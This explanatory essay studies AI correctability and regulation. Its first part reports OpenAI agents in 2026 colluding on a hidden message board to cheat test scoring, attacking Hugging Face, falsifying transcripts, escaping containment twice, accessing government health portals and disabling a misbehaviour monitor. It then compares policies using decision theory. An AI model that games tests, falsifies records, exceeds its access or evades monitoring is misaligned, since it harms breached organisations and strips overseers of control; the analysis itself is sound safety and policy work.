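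Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so most of what follows about how people noticed the problem, decided what to do and made repairs comes from the company itself.

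OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. After the first repair, agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion into its own systems. That alert concerned other activity by the agents inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI connected it to the attack only the next day, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

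OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors that might have worked faster, but it was not running them on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after the incident.

The most damaging mistake was probably the decision not to intervene after the alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The judgement is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, but another 23 days passed before OpenAI contained the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A better monitor helps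 catch signs that would be missed, but making sure someone acts on them requires a rule about who must stop a test, and when.

OpenAI stopped the tests quickly once it understood what was happening, but finding every copy of the model took longer. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more copy on 29 July. Although OpenAI had never released the model, shutting down the last copy took nine days from the start of containment.

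OpenAI's first repair failed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed. Clearing the board did not remove what the model had learned from it, and the agents soon built another board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of the shared service.

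Investigators also had to be careful with the records. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them. The falsifications were small and meant to fool the automated scorer, but people reconstructing an incident depend on the same transcripts.

The agents' cooperation matters for plans that use AI systems to watch one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board during one stage of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also found that some agents refused, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, but there were far too few of them to stop the attack.

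People eventually contained this incident because they had plenty of time. The agents were acting to raise a test score, not to keep control of anything, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could still repair most of the damage later. Private data that agents had copied to a public page was an exception, since nobody can be sure of recalling it. If the harm had become permanent within a week, the same response would have been too late. However, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. The incident is better evidence of how slowly an organisation may respond than of whether a future system could resist a prompt response.

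### After the first repairs

OpenAI tightened its security and wrote a new rule requiring staff to pause any activity that sets off the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

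That was far better than eleven days. But OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed. The delay did little harm because the agent had mostly asked for help with a search task.

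OpenAI said that the training already penalised what the agent did, so a penalty evidently does not guarantee that a model will stop, at least partway through training. The company abandoned that model instead of trying to repair it, and added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should be enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the improvements made after July had proved insufficient. In both July and September, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and an agent found another. Companies face the same problem with human hackers and rarely solve it completely, so the second escape is only modest evidence that advanced AI cannot be corrected. It is stronger evidence against relying on containment alone.

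When OpenAI looked for similar cases it found more, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some. Mediafax also describes an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them. A few days later, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported that agents had disabled an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. This is more troubling than another escape, because people who lose their monitoring may not learn that there is anything to correct.

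California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of those cases public. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks, according to Inc. Russia. It also says it has added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team.

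A rising count of incidents could mean that agents are escaping more often, or that OpenAI has started searching its old records properly, which would be a sign of better correction. The time between each incident and its discovery is more informative, provided the company publishes both dates. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. OpenAI has begun a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

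## What each policy does if AI is correctable and if it is not

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are consistent with AI being correctable and with it not being correctable, so a government still has to plan for both cases. It can at least work out what each policy would do in each case, and how much it would lose by assuming the wrong one. Most policies help with one or two steps of correction and leave the others largely unchanged.

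### Light rules

Under light rules, companies can train and release the models they choose. People can still sue over a faulty product, prosecutors can bring fraud cases, and industry bodies can publish voluntary standards.

The Trump administration comes closest to this position. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A month earlier it had said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

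Technology companies often make a narrower argument. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from tax revenue generated by faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

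If AI is correctable, light rules bring the benefits soonest. But a repairable fault may still kill people before anyone repairs it, so light rules work best when faults do little harm and can be repaired.

If AI cannot be corrected, light rules do almost nothing to prevent the first serious fault. Companies normally take care partly because they expect to pay for the harm they cause, but that incentive fails for a disaster that would leave no courts or claimants. A government that wrongly assumed AI was correctable would have a few years of faster growth before losing everything.

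### Transparency, incident reports and audits

A government can also leave companies free to develop AI but require them to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and let outsiders check their work. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, supports this approach, as does Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

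Such laws mainly help people notice a fault and decide what to do about it. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours.

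That starting point limits how much time the rule can save. In the Australian health portal case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to tell the government. A 72-hour rule covering that incident would have cut the 30 days to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which depended on how well OpenAI was monitoring its own systems.

How the law defines an incident also matters. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that test, although other parts of the definition may catch some near misses. If AI is uncorrectable, near misses are the most useful incidents to report, because nobody will be able to learn from the disaster itself. Bot Mutiny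 also points out that New York's public records law does not cover the reports. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it makes it harder for other developers to learn from those companies' mistakes.

Another weakness is that a company may not do what its published plan promises. An auditor can check this by looking at records and interviewing staff. But an audit of compliance is only as demanding as the plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

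If AI is correctable, transparency measures help developers and regulators find faults sooner, and they cost little compared with training a large model. If it is uncorrectable, they help only when a warning comes in time and somebody has the power to act on it. A government that relied on transparency alone might know more about an approaching disaster than it would under light rules, but still be unable to prevent it.

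### The law at the end of 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force at the end of 2026. Since January it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law as similar to the other two, with independent audits added.

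New York is already preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as sending the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company with these extra duties, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

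Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but none of the administration's attempts to override those laws is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what form their AI policy will take.

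Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

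The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers help the Commission repair problems as well as notice them, provided a recall can still reach the copies in use.

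### Approval on the strength of a safety case

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. If approval were required, the developer would first have to persuade a regulator to accept a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, so the inspector no longer has to find every fault alone.

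Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want AI developers to carry a similar burden of proof and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable models. This would be a form of staged development, in which each step depends on evidence and the power to stop is already in place.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer might make that its system is safe. The first is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which works for many systems today but stops working as they improve. The second is that controls such as monitoring and containment would stop the system whatever it tried. OpenAI's agents twice got around barriers the company had just strengthened, so a regulator should be wary of this argument. If a system could defeat its controls, the developer would have to make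 the third argument, that the system can be trusted not to. This is hard to show if the system behaves well only when it recognises a test. The fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems, but then the regulator needs a good reason to trust those.

The timing of approval matters as much as the standard of proof. A regulator that checked OpenAI's models only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while the company was still testing them internally. Requiring approval before training would cover that period, but the regulator would have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet. It could look at results from smaller models and the developer's containment plans, then approve the training in stages and check the model between them.

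If AI is correctable, requiring approval prevents some accidents and delays some useful products. Large companies can afford the approval process more easily than small ones, so the requirement may also reduce competition. A regulator that wrongly refuses a safe model can reverse the decision later, though people lose the model's benefits for a few months or years.

If AI is uncorrectable, approval could prevent the disaster, but the regulator has to get every decision right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it considers 20 dangerously faulty systems over a decade and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

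$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

If AI is correctable, that mistake may lead to a recall. If it isn't, one mistake is enough.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have a more basic objection, which is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align very capable AI. If they are right, no developer can honestly make a safety case for superintelligence. A strict regulator would refuse every application, so the approval system would in effect become a halt. A regulator under pressure to approve something might accept a weak argument, and its approval could make people overconfident.

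### A long halt by international agreement

MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of more capable AI until it can proceed safely, which might take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

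Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that used more than $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in New York's law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the proposed limit. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI systems.

To enforce this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones as factories produced them, and send inspectors to the data centres that use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why that limit might work. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, about half its rated speed at low precision, the time 16 chips need to reach the ban is

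$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times10^{15}}\approx 6\times10^{7}\text{ seconds},$$

or about two years. The same chips would pass the lower threshold in about a week, however, so the coalition would need other ways to detect unapproved runs of that size.

Controlling chips would not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that better data and algorithms would still bring progress on the same hardware, and considers how governments could check that nobody was doing prohibited research. The ban might have to cover work on training a model across scattered computers, for example, because that would make the chips harder to monitor. Checking what people are studying is more intrusive and less certain than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to do it.

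If AI is uncorrectable, a halt offers more protection than any other policy discussed here, because it prevents the dangerous system from existing. That protection lasts only as long as countries comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The halt also has to give researchers enough time to solve the problem, but a ban on studying more capable systems could slow some safety work.

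If AI is correctable, a long halt gives up years of progress in medicine and other fields. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including losses in industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI in war. But if AI is correctable, governments could probably get many of those benefits from narrower measures.

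The choice is hypothetical for now because, as Scher and colleagues admit, the political will does not exist. They thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the centre of AI policy. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give people time to adapt. They recommend stronger defences against cyberattacks and other threats, better reporting of incidents, and wide access to AI, including models that anyone can download. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against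 superintelligence would make things worse by concentrating power in a few hands.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) recommends resilience for competitive reasons. He expects AI accidents to happen regularly, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. The country that benefits most from AI may therefore be the one that handles accidents best, even if another country develops advanced AI first.

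He illustrates this with a country that starts late but has 5 per cent lower accident costs. With other numbers invented for the purpose, suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 98, so that it gains 2 a year. The follower starts five years later, pays 93.1 for accidents and gains 6.9 a year. It overtakes the leader after $t$ years, where

$$6.9(t-5)=2t,\qquad t\approx 7.$$

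If the leader loses 102 a year to accidents, it has a net loss of 2 a year, while the follower loses 96.9 to accidents and still has a net gain of 3.1. So if accidents cancel out most of the benefits, a small advantage in resilience can matter more than a long head start.

Jackson's practical measures are mostly ordinary. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent cannot reach. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Power and water companies can keep a way of operating without AI, and data centres can build in a way to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others. But a company may see little point in protecting itself if its suppliers don't, since their failures can spread to it. In such cases governments may have to coordinate the effort.

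If AI is correctable, these measures reduce the damage from each fault and make repair less urgent. Many are worth having anyway, because power cuts, hackers and epidemics will continue with or without advanced AI. They also depend on few predictions about how AI will develop.

If AI cannot be corrected, resilience is much less useful. The calculation above assumes that both countries still exist in year seven. Jackson deliberately leaves human extinction out of his scenarios, though he suggests that some of the same measures could help in extreme ones. For instance, a hospital that can still operate by hand can switch off a suspicious system early, before the danger is certain. That could save time against a moderately capable system, but it would help little against a superintelligence that had already escaped.

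Mistakes about wide access to powerful models are more dangerous. If AI is correctable, open models help defenders and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. If it is uncorrectable, a sufficiently capable model cannot be fully recalled once it is published. A government can strengthen its hospitals and power grid without deciding whether to encourage open releases.

### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

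Governments could also focus on the danger of war over AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about what states might do if they believe that the first to develop AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage. A country that expected to lose the race might attack its rival before the rival could finish. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster while AI is being developed, whatever course it takes, and to leave governments as many choices as possible afterwards. It doesn't try to win the race or restrict its pace.

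The Rideout strategy draws on the Cold War. Once the superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, neither could expect to win by striking first, which made a crisis less dangerous. Rideout would similarly make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. The United States would also prepare to respond quickly to new military uses of AI. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes two agencies the strategy would create, one to monitor foreign AI development and one to speed up the response.

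This complements a more general recommendation in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) that national security leaders prepare to adapt their plans whether or not they expect much from AI. It also resembles "radical optionality", the idea that governments should build the capacity to act before they know whether they will need it.

If AI is correctable, Rideout could prevent a war more destructive than any fault in the technology. According to the review, it would probably cost more than its supporters suggest, since it would involve protecting and dispersing facilities, building spare capacity and setting up new agencies. The money would still buy some protection against ordinary attacks and accidents.

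If AI is uncorrectable, Rideout helps only indirectly. A country that feels secure in second place may be less inclined to take risks with safety and more willing to accept a halt later, but development continues in the meantime. Deterrence works by persuading a rival state that an attack would not be worthwhile, and it gives no protection against a misaligned system that people can no longer stop. The review includes the objection that even in the contest between states, AI that rapidly improved itself might leave the slower side permanently behind.

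The strategy's use of backup power and spare sites could make an uncorrectable system more dangerous. These make a data centre hard for an enemy to shut down, but they might also make it hard for its owners to shut down if the AI inside got out of control. Designers could reduce this risk by adding a manual shutoff like the one Gruetzemacher suggests for power plants, though they would also have to protect the shutoff from the enemy.

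### The policies compared

The table assumes that people carry out each measure roughly as its supporters intend. It lists parts of the same policy separately when their effects would differ.

| Measure | If AI is correctable | If AI is uncorrectable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | Early benefits, with some avoidable accidents | Almost nothing prevents the first serious fault | Helps in the correctable case; may do great harm in the other |
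| Published safety plans, incident reports and audits | People find faults sooner, at low cost | Warnings help if someone has the power to act in time | Helps in both, though not enough alone in the uncorrectable case |
| Approval on the strength of a safety case | Fewer accidents, but some delay and less competition | Could prevent disaster, but one wrong approval may be final | Helps in both if the regulator can judge the evidence |
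| Long international halt | Years of lost progress | Strong protection while countries comply | Helps in the uncorrectable case; does harm in the other |
| Manual fallbacks, limits on agents and selective shutdown | Less damage and faster recovery | Easier to stop a system early; little use after a superintelligence escapes | Helps in both, much more in the correctable case |
| Open release of very capable models | Stronger defences and more competition | No complete recall is possible | Helps in the correctable case; may do great harm in the other |
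| Rideout's preparations against AI-enabled attack | Lower risk of war | Less pressure to race, but no limit on development | Helps in both, only indirectly in the uncorrectable case |
| Rideout's hardened and dispersed AI facilities | Harder for a rival to disrupt | May be harder for the owners to shut down | Helps in the correctable case; may do harm in the other without a secure shutoff |

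## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

A government may know what each policy would do in each case and still not know which to adopt, because no policy is best in both. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated policy. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. He thinks there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining policies, but no single correct one.

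The scores below are invented. Each is a number from 0 to 100 that combines everything the government cares about, including medical progress and the chance of permanent disaster.

| Policy | Score if AI is correctable | Score if AI is uncorrectable |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 0 |
| Staged development | 90 | 40 |
| Long halt | 50 | 70 |

None of the three policies dominates another. The government could discard a fourth policy scoring 80 and 35, since staged development scores higher in both cases.

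### Expected value

Someone who can put a probability on the uncorrectable case can weight each score by the probability of its case and add the results. Write $w(a,s)$ for the score of policy $a$ in case $s$, with $C$ for the correctable case and $U$ for the uncorrectable one, and let $p$ be the probability of $U$. The best policy by expected value is the one that maximises

$$(1-p)\,w(a,C)+p\,w(a,U).$$

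This comes to $100-100p$ for light rules, $90-50p$ for staged development and $50+20p$ for the halt. Light rules are best when $p$ is below 20 per cent, staged development when $p$ is between 20 per cent and 4/7 (about 57 per cent), and the halt when $p$ is higher.

The difficulty is agreeing on $p$. An adviser who puts it at 10 per cent will recommend light rules and one who puts it at 70 per cent will recommend a halt, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

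### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin avoids the dispute by looking only at each policy's worst score and choosing the policy whose worst score is highest:

$$\max_a\,\min_s\,w(a,s).$$

The worst scores are 0 for light rules, 40 for staged development and 50 for the halt, so maximin picks the halt. The halt's 50 comes from the correctable case, where it delays progress by years, while staged development's 40 comes from the uncorrectable case. A government using maximin therefore compares losses in two different futures without judging which is more likely.

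Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied it in 1950. A year later Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book, complained that it was too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases. He suggested looking instead at regret, the gap between a policy's score in a given case and the best score available there. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

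$$\min_a\,\max_s\,\Big[\max_b w(b,s)-w(a,s)\Big].$$

If advanced AI can be corrected, the best score is 100, so the regrets are 0 for light rules, 10 for staged development and 50 for the halt. If it can't, the best score is 70, and the regrets are 70, 30 and 0 in the same order. The largest regret is therefore 70 for light rules, 30 for staged development and 50 for the halt. Staged development has the smallest of these, so it is the choice under minimax regret.

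People often confuse maximin with minimax regret, as Manski points out. In an invented example, one medical treatment cures between 30 and 60 per cent of patients and another between 20 and 90 per cent, and any combination of rates within those ranges is possible. Maximin favours the first treatment because its worst cure rate is higher. But a doctor who chooses it could miss out on as much as 60 percentage points, if the true rates are 30 and 90. A doctor who chooses the second could miss out on at most 40, so minimax regret favours the second.

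Economists often use minimax regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) applies the minimax approach to regret and describes that approach as the most widely used in theoretical work on policy choice since 2004. Climate researchers also use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) picks the plan for cutting emissions whose largest regret across a range of climate models is smallest.

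### The Hurwicz rule and satisficing

The Hurwicz rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the best and worst outcomes. The user chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the best score and picks the policy that maximises

$$\alpha\,\max_s w(a,s)+(1-\alpha)\,\min_s w(a,s).$$

A weight of $\alpha = 0$ gives maximin, and $\alpha = 1$ ranks policies by their best outcome alone. With the table's payoffs, the rule gives light rules a score of $100\alpha$, staged development $40+50\alpha$ and the halt $50+20\alpha$. The halt scores highest when $\alpha$ is below one third, staged development when it is between one third and 0.8, and light rules when it is above 0.8.

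The weight is not a probability, because the rule applies it to each policy's best score, whichever case that score comes from. Light rules and staged development score best in the correctable case, while the halt scores best in the uncorrectable case. With a weight of 0.4, the rule gives staged development 60 and the halt 58. Someone who believed that the correctable case had a 40 per cent chance would calculate 60 for staged development and 62 for the halt, and so would prefer the halt.

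In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object to a version of this rule because it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. With five possible futures instead of two, a policy that scores 0, 80, 80, 80 and 100 gets the same rating as one that scores 0, 10, 10, 10 and 100, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

Satisficing means settling for a policy that is good enough. In its simplest form, a government sets a minimum $m$ and accepts any policy that reaches it in every case:

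$$w(a,s)\ge m\quad\text{for every } s.$$

With a minimum of 40, both staged development and the halt pass, and the government needs some other reason to choose between them. With a minimum of 45, only the halt passes, and above 50 no option does. If the same minimum applies to both cases, the maximin choice passes whenever any option does. The government could also set a different minimum for each case. If it required 60 in the correctable case and 30 in the uncorrectable one, only staged development would pass.

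### Two ways to overturn the minimax-regret choice

Staged development wins under minimax regret largely because it scores 40 in the uncorrectable case. That score may be the hardest in the table to estimate, because it depends on whether a regulator would recognise a dangerous system and stop it in time. If the score is $x$ instead of 40, staged development's regret in that case is $70-x$. The halt's largest regret is 50, so the halt wins if less confidence in regulators lowers $x$ below 20.

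Under expected value, the case for staged development weakens more gradually. If staged development scored only 15 in the uncorrectable case, it would still be the best policy for someone who put $p$ between 40 and about 42 per cent. This range is much narrower than before, and few people could claim to know that their estimate fell inside it.

Adding a policy can also change which of the existing policies the government chooses under minimax regret, even if it doesn't choose the new one. Suppose an adviser proposes a permanent ban on more capable AI that scores 10 if AI is correctable and 95 if it is not.

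| Policy | Largest regret among the original three | Largest regret with the ban added |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 70 | 95 |
| Staged development | 30 | 55 |
| Long halt | 50 | 50 |
| Permanent ban | – | 90 |

The ban has a very large regret in the correctable case, because it gives up almost all the benefits of correctable AI. But it raises the best available score in the uncorrectable case from 70 to 95, which adds 25 to the regret of every other policy there. Staged development's largest regret rises from 30 to 55. The halt's regret in that case rises from 0 to 25, but its largest regret is still the 50 it has in the correctable case. Adding the ban therefore changes the choice from staged development to the halt, although nobody has learned anything new about either policy.

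An official who wanted a halt could exploit this by proposing a ban that nobody intended to adopt, as long as it scored above 90 in the uncorrectable case. This would not work under expected value, maximin or the Hurwicz rule, because a policy's rating under those rules depends only on its own scores. A new policy may win, but it cannot change the order of the old ones.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that regret measures how much a government loses by not knowing which case is real, and that this loss depends on what else the government could have done. If a ban is possible, a government that chooses staged development in the uncorrectable case has passed up 55 points. This reply is fair for policies that a government could carry out, which suggests agreeing on a list of realistic policies before anyone scores them, though people could still disagree about what belongs on it.

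### The argument for maximin in AI regulation

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), published in Lawfare, argues that when a new technology carries a serious but uncertain risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin and choose the approach whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson, a legal scholar, replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, including climate change and pandemics. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equivalent.

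Tokson mainly compares regulation with doing little or waiting. In the table, this roughly corresponds to comparing staged development with light rules, and maximin favours staged development by 40 to 0. If the long halt is also an option, maximin favours the halt. Yet he praised SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He called it a small step, but a government that followed maximin strictly would probably have to go much further.

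In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) examines when maximin makes sense. Knightian uncertainty is the kind of deep uncertainty in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems sensible to take the second.

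The example works because the extra $50 matters so little compared with being alive. John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought the rule suited situations in which people cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threatened outcome must be realistic.

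Sunstein's main concern is the condition about gains. If people would give up almost nothing to avoid a possible catastrophe, maximin is trivial, because everyone agrees that they should avoid it. But precautions usually mean giving up a lot, and eliminating the worst outcomes from AI could mean losing large gains in health, safety and income. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by following maximin.

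In his example, one option has outcomes ranging from −5 to 10 and another has outcomes ranging from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Whether that is wise depends on what the numbers represent. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience and 15 is far better than 10, the second option looks better. If the difference between −5 and −6 is the difference between life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

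Applying these questions to the table splits the maximin recommendation into two steps. Moving from light rules to staged development loses 10 points in the correctable case and gains 40 in the uncorrectable one, which is fairly close to the situation Rawls described. Moving from staged development to a halt loses another 40 points in the correctable case and gains another 30 in the uncorrectable one. Someone might still think this worthwhile, but hardly because they care little about what they would give up. Sunstein's reasoning therefore supports rejecting light rules more strongly than it supports choosing a halt.

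He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that it knows are likely. If it spends heavily to guard against the worst case of each possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the likely hazards. A government worried about AI is in a similar position, since it also has to prepare for war, epidemics and power failures.

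Sunstein (2020) had already concluded in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. But *Maximin* also lists Knightian uncertainty among the conditions that make the rule attractive, while warning about high costs and lost "miracles", meaning unlikely but enormous benefits. In the later article, he calls strong protective measures reasonable when people face an unknown chance of genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If they end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". An unnecessary safety test is easier to accept than an unnecessary halt lasting decades.

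### Objections to maximin

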